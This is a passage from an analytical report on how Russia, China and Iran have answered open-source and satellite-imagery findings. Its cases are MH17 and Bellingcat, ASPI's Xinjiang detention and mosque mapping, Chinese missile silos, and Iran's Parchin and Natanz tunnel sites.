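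On 17 September 2018 the defence ministry went further and called the videos of the Buk fakes. One of them was the Luhansk video, which it had presented as genuine in 2014. Another was a clip of the truck in Donetsk. The ministry's experts had drawn lines along objects in that clip and found that they did not all meet at one point, as parallel lines should when seen in perspective. The Netherlands Forensic Institute, which had examined the clip in 2016, tested the new claim. Its examiners explained that the method works only for lines known to be exactly parallel, and that the clip had been filmed from a moving car. When several of them repeated the exercise separately, they got clearly different meeting points. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service, Russia never sent investigators its experts' reports.

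In a 2018 interview with Euronews, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Bellingcat "is connected to special services" and that they leaked information through it to influence public opinion. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Accuses Bellingcat of Serving Western Intelligence* quotes him as saying that this was no secret and that Western journalists wrote about it openly. Two years earlier, the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had distrusted the group because nobody knew who they were.

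The allegation that Bellingcat works with spy agencies would damage a finding that rests on documents outsiders cannot obtain, since an agency could choose which ones to leak. It matters much less for a street video whose location anyone can check. But it lets a government avoid disputing each location, and Russian officials kept using it. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, reports that Russia's representative in court called Bellingcat "a cell of the British special services".

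### From rebuttal to prohibition

On 15 July 2022, less than five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, prosecutors in Moscow declared Bellingcat an "undesirable organisation". The decision named Bellingcat's British company and Dutch foundation, as well as The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet legally based in Latvia, according to Interfax's *Prosecutor General's Office brands Bellingcat, Insider, Czech NGO undesirable in Russia* (2022). Both outlets were already on Russia's list of "foreign agents". A 2015 law allows Russia to ban organisations as undesirable, and TASS's *Bellingcat and The Insider declared undesirable in Russia* counted 56 of them at the time.

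An organisation labelled "undesirable" must stop all activity in Russia and dissolve itself, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia declares Amnesty International an ‘undesirable’ organisation* (2025). The label also puts people outside the organisation at risk. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that any Russian who cooperated with Bellingcat or The Insider, or cited their work, would face criminal prosecution.

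Prosecutors justified the decision by calling the outlets a threat to Russia's constitutional order and security, according to the Associated Press' *Russia outlaws two investigative outlets as ‘undesirable’* (2022). They can ban an outlet on that ground without showing that any of its findings are false. Higgins said he did not see how the authorities could enforce the ban, since Bellingcat had no staff, money or legal presence in Russia. The likelier purpose, given in a Bellingcat statement quoted in The New Arab's *Russia bans investigative outlet Bellingcat, branding it security threat*, was to discourage Russians from using its investigations and other media from referring to them.

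In April 2023 Russia listed Christo Grozev of Bellingcat as a foreign agent, partly for taking part in an undesirable organisation, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported. In June prosecutors banned Novaya Gazeta Europe, partly for publishing material from Bellingcat and other banned groups. In August they banned the Conflict Intelligence Team, which tracks Russia's wars from open sources, and called its members "pseudo-journalists", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. The team's founder, Ruslan Leviev, is Russian, so foreign nationality was evidently not the deciding factor. Russia banned Amnesty International in May 2025.

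Bellingcat could go on publishing as before. The law mainly reduces the number of people inside Russia who can safely repeat its findings or help test them, including any Russian analysts who might have confirmed a finding against their own country's interest.

### How investigators and a court checked the material

The Dutch criminal case shows how much of the open-source evidence held up when officials examined it themselves. In July 2017, for example, someone emailed investigators a picture of a Buk on a trailer, with no data about when or where it was taken. The investigators published it that October and asked the public for help. Bellingcat soon identified the place as Illicha Avenue in Donetsk, and the investigators reached the same answer through their own search of public sources.

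They then compared the photograph with evidence that Bellingcat did not have. Meteorologists calculated from the light that the photograph, if taken on 17 July 2014, was taken between 08:48 and 09:32. Phone records placed two members of the Buk's escort on Illicha Avenue at about that time, and in an intercepted call one of them told a companion to stop in the left lane, where the photograph shows the truck. Three witnesses had also told investigators in 2015 that the Buk was in the left lane. They could not have taken that detail from the photograph, which was not published until 2017.

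Investigators also repeated the "3x2" comparison on a larger scale. They listed 15 features of the launcher in the images from 17 and 18 July, then collected 2,481 pictures of such launchers, mostly from Ukraine and Russia. Among launchers photographed on other dates, only 3x2 of the 53rd Brigade had all 15. In April and June 2018, the investigators asked Russia where that vehicle had been in the weeks around the crash. Russia replied that the images from Ukraine were manipulated and that it therefore had no reason to answer. An army may have good reasons to keep its movements secret, but if 3x2 had been in its garage that day, the brigade's records would have been the most useful evidence Russia could have produced.

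On 17 November 2022, the Hague District Court (2022) sentenced two Russians, Igor Girkin and Sergey Dubinskiy, and a Ukrainian, Leonid Kharchenko, to life in prison in their absence, and acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov. The judges had no doubt that a Buk missile fired from a field near Pervomaiskyi, south of Snizhne, had destroyed the aircraft.

Open-source images were an important part of the MH17 evidence, but the judges relied on them only after checks. The Hague District Court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) explains that experts had examined the camera and memory card behind one set of smoke-trail photographs, and that the court had ordered extra tests on a video and a photograph of the Buk. Nobody found signs of tampering. The court also used two photographs of the trail from an unknown person on the internet, because their landmarks pointed to the same area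 as the first set. It combined the images with satellite images, phone intercepts, missile fragments from the wreckage and the account of a separatist fighter who had been near the field.

Some of the accused had suggested outside court that the evidence was fake. The judges thought it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so many different kinds of material so quickly and consistently without leaving a trace. This is an answer to the foreign ministry's argument about social media, because a post can count as proof once enough independent evidence supports it.

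Pulatov's lawyers also objected that the evidence came from one side, since much of it had passed through the SBU. The court replied that prosecutors had always acknowledged this and had run additional checks because of it. The ministry's 2016 concern was therefore reasonable, and the remedy was to verify the SBU's material rather than discard it.

The judges treated Almaz-Antey in much the same way. They recognised its expertise, but noted that it belonged to the Russian state, was under sanctions over MH17 and was connected to authorities whose evidence had repeatedly turned out to be forged. They said the company therefore had to show its reasoning so that others could reproduce it, though these facts alone did not make its findings worthless. Dutch and Belgian specialists testified that they could not follow its methods, and the court gave no weight to the launch site the company had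 identified.

One of Almaz-Antey's objections could be tested, and a test explosion refuted it. The newer type of Buk warhead contains bow-tie-shaped pieces of metal that weigh 8.1 grams. The company argued that a piece found in a crew member's body, at 5.7 grams, was too light to be one of them. In the test, some of these pieces shrank to 2.5 grams.

The Netherlands lost 196 citizens on Flight MH17, so Russia could fairly call it an interested party. But those deaths gave the Dutch a strong interest in finding the culprit, which is not quite the same as an interest in blaming Russia. The Dutch judges also acquitted one defendant, said they could not tell who had ordered the launch or why, and rebuked the prosecutors for putting evidence online during the trial. A court determined to please its government would have had little reason to do these things.

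### Russia's response to official findings

On the day of the verdict, a Russian foreign ministry spokesman said Moscow would study it because "every nuance matters" (Euronews, 2022). Russia soon called the verdict politically motivated and one of the most scandalous in legal history (DutchNews.nl, 2022).

Two international bodies reached similar conclusions in 2025. On 12 May the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, voted that Russia had broken international air law (ICAO, 2025). The Netherlands and Australia had brought the case in 2022, and Russia had stopped taking part in mid-2024, according to Gwara Media, a Ukrainian outlet. On 9 July the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible. It found that Russia's denials and obstruction of the investigations had added to the suffering of the victims' relatives.

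Neither the ICAO council nor the European Court of Human Rights seems to have repeated the forensic work. Ukrainian News' *Russia appeals to International Court of Justice ICAO decision on flight MH17* reports that the Russian foreign ministry complained that the council had taken account of the Dutch-led technical and criminal investigations. Russia had earlier declined to give the European court the information and evidence it requested, according to a summary on the legal database Lexploria. The court's judgment, *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), drew inferences from the limited access that independent monitors had had to the area. The three decisions therefore overlap a good deal, and a third state should not count them as three separate confirmations. The Dutch case included the most thorough check of the open-source images.

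Moscow rejected the findings even when they had official status. Peskov said of the European court's judgment, "we consider it void", according to *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine* (2025). Russia had by then left the European human rights convention.

International inspectors have faced similar treatment elsewhere. Stewart, in *Defending Weapons Inspections from the Effects of Disinformation* (2021), describes how Syria, Russia and Iran spread conflicting stories about chemical attacks in Syria after inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a treaty body that Syria had joined, had confirmed the attacks. Stewart, who then worked at an American national laboratory, blames disinformation for much of the failure to punish Syria, but concedes that Russia's veto in the UN Security Council might have prevented action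 anyway.

On 18 September 2025, Russia appealed the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. It contested the jurisdiction, the law, the factual findings and the procedure, according to the Associated Press' *Russia appeals global aviation agency’s decision blaming it for downing MH17* (2025). Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025) quotes the foreign ministry on "opportunistic political motives", an investigation led by an interested party and "fabricated evidence" from Ukraine. Russia had made the same complaints about Bellingcat nine years earlier, but because the appeal disputes the facts, judges may ask for the proof that Higgins never got.

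## How has China answered think-tank and satellite findings?

China controls the sites that foreign analysts have photographed on its territory, whereas the MH17 evidence came from a war zone that Russia said it did not control. Beijing could therefore settle most arguments about these sites by letting outsiders in, but it has seldom done so. Its officials have answered some satellite findings at length and others hardly at all.

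### How ASPI mapped Xinjiang

In September 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank founded by the Australian government, published two datasets on Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. ASPI had located about 380 suspected detention sites and estimated how many mosques the authorities had demolished or damaged.

The researchers looked for detention sites by searching night-time satellite images for places that had lit up since 2017, when mass detentions began. They then checked sharper daytime images for walls, watchtowers and barbed wire, and sorted the sites into four tiers by visible security. *Uncovering China's Muslim gulag* (2020), published on ASPI's own commentary site, The Strategist, says the team also drew on earlier work by journalists and other researchers. They used construction tenders and witness accounts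 as well.

A prison with watchtowers is fairly easy to recognise in satellite images, but the lowest-security sites can look like ordinary schools or hospitals. VOA's *China Falsely Attacks Aussie Think Tank Documenting Uyghur Persecution* reports that ASPI distinguished them by the fencing that enclosed individual buildings and the wire "tunnels" that restricted where people could walk.

For *Cultural erasure*, Ruser, Leibold and colleagues (2020) found the exact locations of a sample of 533 mosques in Xinjiang, where a 2004 census had counted more than 24,000. They used only images from before 2017, so that a later demolition could not influence their judgment of whether a building had been a mosque. In images from 2019 and 2020, 170 of the 533 were gone, 175 had lost domes, minarets or other parts, and 188 looked unchanged.

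The team then extended these rates to the whole region, one prefecture (a large administrative district) at a time. If the sample included more than 2.5% of a prefecture's mosques, they applied the local rate of destruction. Otherwise they used the average of the local and regional rates. They left the capital, Urumqi, out of the regional rate because it had a quarter of the sample but only 1.4% of the region's mosques. They estimated that about 8,450 mosques had been demolished and 7,550 damaged, together 65% of the total.

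Ruser and colleagues give a margin of error of 4%. If that means percentage points, it matches what a simple random sample of 533 would produce and amounts to roughly 1,000 mosques either way. But the team used the mosques it could find rather than a random sample. Most of the undamaged ones had never had visible Islamic architecture, so the estimate is too high if domed mosques were easier to find. On the other hand, the method counts a mosque as undamaged even if the authorities have padlocked it or turned it into a café.

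### Four official replies

Chinese officials responded to ASPI at least four times in the next seven months. Most of the replies both attacked the institute and made claims about the sites.

| Reply | About ASPI | About the findings |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020, foreign ministry | Takes foreign money to invent lies about China | There are no detention camps. One site is an electronics park and another a "five star" residential area. Xinjiang has 24,000 mosques |
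| November 2020, Xinjiang government | A tool of the US government | ASPI treats any building with an outer wall as a detention centre. The sites include a government office, care homes, logistics parks and high schools |
| January 2021, foreign ministry | A source of fabrications, along with the German scholar Adrian Zenz | Nothing specific |
| April 2021, Xinjiang government | Backed by the US State Department and arms dealers | 343 of the 380 sites are schools, government offices, hospitals, homes, shops and the like |

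The State Department did help pay for the research, as ASPI's report discloses, but that funding is not evidence of whether a particular building had watchtowers. The claims in the right-hand column are more useful because outsiders can check some of them.

ASPI's lead researcher, Nathan Ruser, replied with evidence about the "five star" residential area, according to Castro (2020), writing for a fact-checking site funded by the US government. Satellite images from April 2017 showed four apartment blocks closed off from the rest of an estate, with barbed-wire fences going up between them. Official construction tenders also referred to a camp inside the estate. Most of the internal fencing came down in early 2019. Ruser could not work out which industrial park the ministry meant.

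*Use of Xinjiang satellite images 'misleading'* (Cui and Mao, 2020), an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, reports that the regional spokesman, Ilijan Anayt, showed photographs of the buildings in November. But a photograph of a school in 2020 doesn't show how the building was used in 2018. *A review of pre-trial detention centers in Xinjiang*, by the Xinjiang Victims Database, a project that documents individual detainees, describes how local governments turned schools, hospitals and housing complexes into makeshift camps in 2017, before larger ones were ready. The spokesman could therefore have been right about what a building was for, and ASPI about how the authorities had used it.

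The January reply came after the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, accused China of genocide. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, blamed ASPI and Zenz for the accusation, The New Daily (2021) reported. ASPI responded that the ministry had never addressed the detail of its work. That was slightly exaggerated, since the ministry had disputed two sites in September, but Hua's remarks had not addressed the detail.

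The April briefing gave the most specific answer, with a figure for the whole list. Mai, in *Xinjiang ‘internment camps’*, notes that the spokesman, Xu Guixiang, did not say what the other 37 buildings were. Even if all 37 were places of detention, the number looks too low. China doesn't deny having ordinary prisons and pre-trial detention centres, and ASPI's list was meant to include any that were built or greatly expanded since 2017. In March 2025 the Xinjiang Victims Database published a list of 199 current and former pre-trial centres, most of them identified from documents. It dates more than 30 new county-level centres to the years from 2017 to 2020. Those alone would account for nearly all of Xu's 37, so almost none of the 37 could be new prisons.

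Xu also said that of the 12,050 people named in three foreign databases of victims, 1,342 had never existed and 3,244 were serving prison sentences. By the government's own account, then, about 30% of the real people on those lists were in prison. Xu presented these figures as a rebuttal, but they confirm that many of the people reported missing were locked up. Whether they had committed crimes remains in dispute.

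ASPI corrected its list, but not because of the briefing. By the time VOA asked, it had added 11 sites and removed six. Four of the six were duplicates, and the other two no longer seemed to be detention centres.

### What other investigators found

Two weeks after Xu's briefing, officials showed journalists around a detention centre at Dabancheng, near Urumqi, which ASPI had described as the largest camp in Xinjiang. Associated Press' *Room for 10,000* (2021) estimates that one section had 240 cells and that the whole site could hold at least 10,000 people. Officials insisted that the site had no connection with the "training centres" that Beijing says it has closed. But a 2018 Reuters photograph shows a sign at the entrance labelling it a vocational training centre, according to ChurchLeaders' reprint of the AP article. ASPI was right that the site was used for detention, and the officials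 disputed only the kind of detention.

BuzzFeed News had found many of the compounds by a different method, described in *Blanked-Out Spots on China's Maps Helped Us Uncover Xinjiang's Camps* (2020). Its reporters noticed that the Chinese internet company Baidu had blanked out certain squares on its online maps, and they used those squares to decide where to look in satellite images. They identified more than 260 fortified compounds built since 2017. The Open Technology Fund, which gets its money from the US government, helped fund the project, so Beijing could raise the same objection as it did to ASPI, although anyone could have checked the blank squares.

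Other studies depended on ASPI's list. For *Have Any of Xinjiang's Detention Facilities Closed?*, Robinson and Mann (2021) of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, measured night-time light at ASPI's 380 locations. They concluded that at least 87% still looked active and that only 11 had probably closed. This is weak support for ASPI's identifications, because they assumed the sites were detention centres unless they saw evidence otherwise. They also published through a project of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government.

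Amnesty International was better placed to test Beijing's claim that it had closed its training centres. Amnesty's *The debate around the evolution of the internment camp system* used former detainees' descriptions to identify 29 camps and examined images of them from May 2021. Nearly all had lost their security features and had probably stopped operating as camps. This partly supports the claim, although many detainees may have gone to prisons instead. It doesn't necessarily contradict RAND. A camp that becomes a school again still has its lights on at night, and released detainees were more likely to describe the early, makeshift camps.

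The mosque findings have been checked less thoroughly. Castro reports that the *New York Times* used satellite images and visits to southern Xinjiang to confirm much of ASPI's work. The government's figure of 24,000 mosques is weak evidence against ASPI's findings, because it is close to the 2004 census count and could be out of date.

In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. That October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, not to debate the report. Some governments may have doubted the evidence, but others probably valued their relations with China or disliked singling out any country for criticism, so the vote is weak evidence of whom they believed.

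The combined evidence leaves little doubt that China built a very large detention system and that ASPI located much of it. It is less certain that ASPI identified any one low-security site correctly, particularly when the identification rests on fences in a satellite image and nobody has found a tender or a witness.

### Missile silos and the wind-farm theory

Chinese officials said much less about the missile silos. On 30 June 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that researchers at the James Martin Center in California had found about 120 apparent silos under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province. The researchers included Jeffrey Lewis, whose team had debunked the fake Iranian nuclear site in 2015. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) announced a second field, near Hami, in July, and a third was soon found near Ordos.

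When asked about Hami, China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the situation, according to *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* in *Arms Control Today*. Liu and Huang reported in the *South China Morning Post* (*Is China building a vast network of nuclear missile silos?*) that some Chinese military analysts dismissed the Yumen report because they considered silos obsolete and too easy to attack. Other commentators thought the "silos" were the foundations of wind turbines. A 2021 *Global Times* editorial, *US triggers China's urgency to strengthen nuclear deterrent*, repeated this theory but said that no official source had confirmed it. The wind-farm theory was therefore never an official denial, although people outside China could easily have taken it for one.

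In *WashPost-quoted researcher amateur to say suspected silos are for DF-41* (2021), Hu Xijin, then the paper's editor-in-chief, argued that China should neither confirm nor deny the silo report, because leaving others to guess was part of deterrence. He said the Americans wanted to force China into a statement about its nuclear plans. He called Lewis an amateur for suggesting that the silos were for the DF-41, a missile that China can move by road, but he didn't deny that they were silos.

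Evidence from the next few months contradicted the wind-farm theory. Inflatable shelters had hidden most of the construction, and by late 2021 workers had removed more than 40 of them. *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes what appeared to be silo hatches underneath, matching those at a known missile training area at Jilantai. Windmill sites elsewhere in China had similar spacing, but sharper images showed that their structures were much smaller and very different. Imagery analyst James Lewis did find a new wind farm connected to the silo area, but the FAS points out that some American silos also have windmills nearby.

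In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos with DF-31-class missiles (quoted in Erickson 2025). If so, Jeffrey Lewis may have guessed the wrong missile in 2021, but this would not support Hu's reasoning, since the DF-31 is also solid-fuelled and road-mobile. China had shown a missile canister marked "DF-31BJ" at a military parade that September. The J probably stands for *jing*, or "well", the Chinese military's word for a silo.

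Even then the foreign ministry did not confirm the silos. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the Pentagon report (Liu and Liu, 2025, *Pentagon's Claim of China's ICBM a Pretext for US to Upgrade Nuclear Power*). A Chinese white paper had recently described improvements in early warning and in the survivability of China's nuclear forces, but it did not confirm the Pentagon's account of how China would use them, according to Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Construction has continued, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes all three silo fields as still under development.

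### Sanctions and the charge of espionage

Analysts who study Xinjiang have also faced penalties. On 22 March 2021 the European Union imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang. Within hours China sanctioned a group of European individuals and organisations, including Zenz and the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a large research institute in Berlin. The sanctions barred Zenz from entering China and MERICS from doing business there. MERICS works on many subjects besides Xinjiang, so the sanctions also cut off researchers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

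In December 2023 China sanctioned Kharon, a Los Angeles data firm; Edmund Xu, its director of investigations; and Nicole Morgret, an analyst affiliated with a Washington research group. It barred them from China, froze any assets they had there and forbade anyone in China to deal with them. The foreign ministry called this retaliation for the US government's annual report on Xinjiang, according to Associated Press' *‘China will not flinch’* (2023). Morgret had written about forced labour, and ASPI thanked her as a peer reviewer in its mosque report. There is nothing improper about this overlap in a small field, but it means that ASPI's work and hers are not fully independent.

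Both sets of sanctions followed an action by a Western government, not the publication of a particular finding. An analyst's risk of being sanctioned therefore seems to depend partly on whether governments use the research. Later targets include two Canadian groups that campaign for Uyghur and Tibetan rights (December 2024) and TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes computer chips apart (October 2025).

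People inside China face a more serious threat. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. A revised counter-espionage law that took effect that July covers state secrets and other documents and data that bear on national security, a category broad enough to worry anyone who sends company records or photographs abroad. The Ministry of State Security has also warned the public that foreign spies piece together secrets from public material, such as military enthusiasts' photos.

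Any government may reasonably worry about this, since many harmless facts can add up to a sensitive one. But that worry is hard to reconcile with the claim that foreign analysts simply make things up, because if they did, the security ministry would have little reason to protect the raw material. The law also discourages local researchers from checking foreign findings, as Russia's ban on Bellingcat does.

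### When Beijing quotes foreigners

Chinese state media regularly report figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on American military spending and arms sales, so Beijing doesn't reject Western research on principle. SIPRI also estimates the size of China's nuclear arsenal, which it put at 350 warheads in 2021. This estimate suits China's argument that the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first, since China publishes no total of its own to compare with theirs.

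Chinese officials answer selectively, however. The Standard's *China implies US hypocrisy over nuclear disarmament* reports that when Lin Jian was asked about the loaded silos in 2025, he replied that the United States had the largest nuclear arsenal and should make deep cuts. SIPRI's figures give Russia slightly more warheads, so they support his general point but not his ranking.

Chinese officials also cite Western critics of Western researchers. Ilijan said that even Australian academics thought ASPI's research worthless, and Hua said that ASPI's and Zenz's own compatriots had questioned their integrity. Both were relying on the idea that criticism is more credible when it comes from the researchers' own side, but in the reported comments neither official identified an error at a particular site.

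### Does the subject or the source matter more?

China's answers seem to depend little on who produced the evidence, though the silo case is only a rough test. In 2021 the silo claims came from academics and from the FAS, whose work private foundations had funded. In 2025 they came from the Pentagon, a source Beijing considers deeply hostile. The foreign ministry gave almost the same answer both times. On Xinjiang, China treated ASPI, which takes money from governments, much like the Xinjiang Victims Database, which the Russian-American researcher Gene Bunin started. Rickleton's *China hounds Xinjiang data collectors* reports that China blocked the database's website in 2018. Xu later called both ASPI and the database products of anti-China forces.

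The subject of a finding therefore seems to predict Beijing's response better than the source does. Beijing loses little by staying silent about silos and, if Hu is right, its silence helps to deter an attack. Silence about Xinjiang was riskier once Western governments had begun to impose sanctions and speak of genocide. The source matters more to what officials say once they have decided to respond; for example, they can truthfully point to a State Department grant. These are only two disputes, and China had strong reasons to resist the accusations in both. Its response to a finding it had no particular reason to fear would better show whether it minds a Western source.

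## How have Iran and North Korea answered satellite findings?

UN nuclear inspectors have examined some of the same Iranian sites as the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, so anyone can compare what Tehran told an international body with what it told Americans. China offers no such comparison. The institute published the April 2025 report on the Natanz tunnels, and its president, David Albright, used to be a UN nuclear inspector. North Korea expelled its last inspectors in 2009, so nobody has been able to check findings about its missile bases on the ground.

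### Demolition at Parchin

Parchin is a large military complex south-east of Tehran. In November 2011 the IAEA reported that Iran had installed a large, drum-shaped steel chamber there in 2000, strong enough to contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. Weapon designers can use such a chamber to compress a dummy bomb core and film the shock wave to check whether it is symmetrical. The agency asked to visit in February 2012. Iran called Parchin a conventional military site and wanted a wider agreement on the agency's questions before allowing a visit.

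The Institute for Science and International Security's satellite images from 25 May 2012 showed heavy machinery tracks across the site and no trace of two small buildings near the suspected test building that had been intact in early April. The institute said this raised concerns that Iran was trying to raze the site before letting inspectors in, the Taipei Times reported. By 25 July the surrounding ground looked bulldozed and flattened, according to the Iran Times, and workers had probably washed and sanded the inside of the main building. Satellite images can't show sanding indoors, but the institute had evidence of water at the site and suggested that workers might be using it to clean the buildings.

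Iran denied any clean-up and described the work as routine construction. Its envoy to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said that "this kind of noise and allegations are baseless". He spoke after a closed IAEA briefing where diplomats had seen what appeared to be similar images, and the institute posted its own hours later. Soltanieh was therefore dismissing the UN agency's evidence, in much the same terms Iran later used for the institute's.

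Iran had some reason to see the institute and the IAEA as connected. The Christian Science Monitor's *Satellite images suggest Iran cleaning up past nuclear weapons-related work* describes the institute as a channel the IAEA used to make restricted reports public, so the two may not have been fully independent sources. But passing on a UN body's reports does not mean the institute was working for Washington.

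### The road-work explanation

Iran and six world powers concluded a nuclear deal on 14 July 2015. Three weeks later the institute published new images of Parchin. They showed a bulldozer or steamroller, new structures and container-like objects, and the institute suggested that Iran was cleaning up again before inspectors arrived. Iran said the vehicles belonged to road works near the Mamloo Dam.

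Outsiders could test that explanation, unlike the 2012 claim of routine construction. Ynetnews reported that the institute found no sign of work on the road near the dam in images from 12, 19 and 26 July. The institute also thought it made little sense for a road crew to park three kilometres south of the dam.

Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, blamed opponents of the deal, who he said "have spread these lies before". He said their goal was to damage the agreement, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Rejects Allegations About Activity At Parchin*. The institute denied on Twitter that it was an opponent, writing "We are neutral", according to The Jordan Times. The state of the dam road didn't depend on whether the institute was neutral, which no satellite image could show.

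Albright's fuller reply made the institute look less independent. In *What Iran’s Hostile Reaction to the Parchin Issue Means*, he wrote that US intelligence officials and members of Congress had raised the concern first, and that the institute had only published images of the activity. He meant that Zarif was calling them liars too, but an Iranian official could just as easily read the reply as an admission that the institute was following up a lead from the US government. The images were still commercial, so others could examine them.

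At least one Western analyst disputed the satellite findings about Parchin. An assessment series published by SIPRI (2015), the Stockholm institute whose figures Chinese media often quote, found no trucks or earth-moving there. It concluded from the July images that "nothing whatsoever is happening of any kind or scale of the slightest interest". Another part of the series dismissed a claim about two roofs that looked white in some pictures and blotchy in others.

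On 27 August the IAEA reported that it had continued to see vehicles, equipment and probable construction materials at the site, as well as what appeared to be a small extension to a building. This supported the institute's claim that there was activity at the site, but not its view of what the activity was for. The extension also made the road-work explanation look incomplete at best. Iran's new envoy, Reza Najafi, called the allegations "worn-out" and said that construction at Parchin was Iran's right, according to Tasnim's *No Need for IAEA Permission for Construction in Parchin Site* (2015). His reply disputed the agency's authority but didn't address its description of the site.

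### What inspectors found at Parchin

Iran gave the IAEA much more than it had given the public. On the day of the nuclear deal, which promised Iran relief from sanctions, Iran and the agency also signed a "road-map" for settling old questions about weapons research by the end of the year. Iran sent written explanations, met the agency's experts and allowed sampling at Parchin. The head of the IAEA entered the main building there on 20 September.

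The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports that the visitors saw no chamber, but did see signs of recent refurbishment, an unusual floor and a ventilation system that looked unfinished. Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained no explosive compounds or ingredients that would have pointed to long-term storage. The refurbishment may have removed traces that would have supported Iran's explanation.

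Iranian officials also contested the IAEA's satellite images by producing an aerial photograph, which was Iran's most substantial answer to any of the imagery. In response, the agency obtained more images from several sources, and these supported its earlier indications that a large cylinder had stood at the site in the summer of 2000.

The report largely confirmed what the institute had seen in 2012. From commercial images, the agency counted five demolished buildings or structures and described extensive scraping of the ground. It concluded that this work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened at Parchin. It did not say that Iran had intended this, and it never established that the suspected tests had taken place. The samples included two particles of processed natural uranium, which the agency considered too few to show a connection with nuclear material.

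Tehran could also object that much of the original information about the chamber came from governments the IAEA doesn't name. The evidence of the demolition is harder to attribute to a hostile source, because anyone could buy the satellite pictures.

### The tunnels near Natanz

By 2025 attention had moved to Mount Kolang Gaz La, which Western officials call Pickaxe Mountain. The institute's April report relied on images taken up to 29 March. The images showed workers installing wall panels around the mountain from the north and east, with a gap still on the west. The mountain contains two tunnel complexes. The older one dates from 2007, and Iran had been building the larger one for several years.

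Albright and Burkhard inferred from the wall that both complexes might soon be in use. They also thought the larger one could hold a small secret enrichment plant, since Iran was making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without IAEA monitoring. They acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether the larger complex was operating, and that no evidence had emerged that the older one had ever housed a centrifuge plant.

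Araghchi's post that day did not name the institute, but Dawn's *Think tank accuses Iran of fortifying ‘buried nuclear sites’* (2025) calls it an "apparent response". Besides attacking his critics' motives, he wrote that Iran's security services were on high alert because of past attempts at sabotage and assassination. Albright and Burkhard had similarly read the wall as a sign that Iran was increasingly worried about intruders. The two sides roughly agreed on why Iran was building the wall but disagreed about what it protected.

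Iran had already offered an innocent answer to that question too. In 2020, after probable sabotage destroyed a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, the head of its nuclear programme said that a larger replacement would go "in the heart of the mountain". Iran would have wanted a wall even if the tunnels held only an assembly workshop, so the wall is very weak evidence of a secret enrichment plant.

Iran's refusal to explain itself to the IAEA is more telling. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that all countries must tell the agency in advance about facilities around nuclear sites, and that Iran's claim to be exempt was "unique in the world". He said he couldn't rule out that the tunnels would hold undeclared material, but would not speculate about Iran's intentions.

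Israel attacked Iran seven weeks after Araghchi's post, as he had feared, and on 22 June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's three main nuclear sites. His assurance that the IAEA was monitoring every milligram of enriched uranium soon became untrue. Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, and the agency lost track of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade.

That September an American interviewer asked Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, about a *Washington Post* report on new satellite images of the mountain. He answered that making claims from satellites was easy and that inspectors could "come and see for themselves", according to Iran Daily's *Iran ready to prove peaceful nuclear aims for sanctions removal* (2025). He was right that a picture of a tunnel entrance doesn't show what is inside. But his offer depended on European governments stopping their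 effort to restore UN sanctions, and they did not stop.

Rodgers points out in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity* that Tehran was asking for inspections while barring the inspectors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, compared images from 30 June and 30 September and found that the wall now ran all the way round. Rodgers lists three possible uses for the tunnels, all consistent with the images: the centrifuge workshop that Iran had announced, metalworking previously done at Isfahan, or secret enrichment.

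The Institute for Science and International Security sometimes read more into its images than they could support. In a later update, it asked whether Iran had moved uranium into the mountain before the American strikes. It said an image of a truck leaving the tunnel area on the morning of 18 June heightened this concern, but a truck leaving a building site could be carrying almost anything.

Araghchi told the Associated Press in November 2025 that Iran had no undeclared enrichment and that all its facilities were under IAEA monitoring (Shelton, 2025, *Iran foreign minister says Tehran not enriching uranium*). The IAEA still had no access to the bombed sites at the time. In July 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, went further and denied any nuclear activity at the mountain (Xinhua, 2026, *伊朗外交部否认镐山存在核活动*). His denial fits Iran's 2020 account only if the workshop wasn't running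 or he didn't count assembling centrifuges as nuclear activity.

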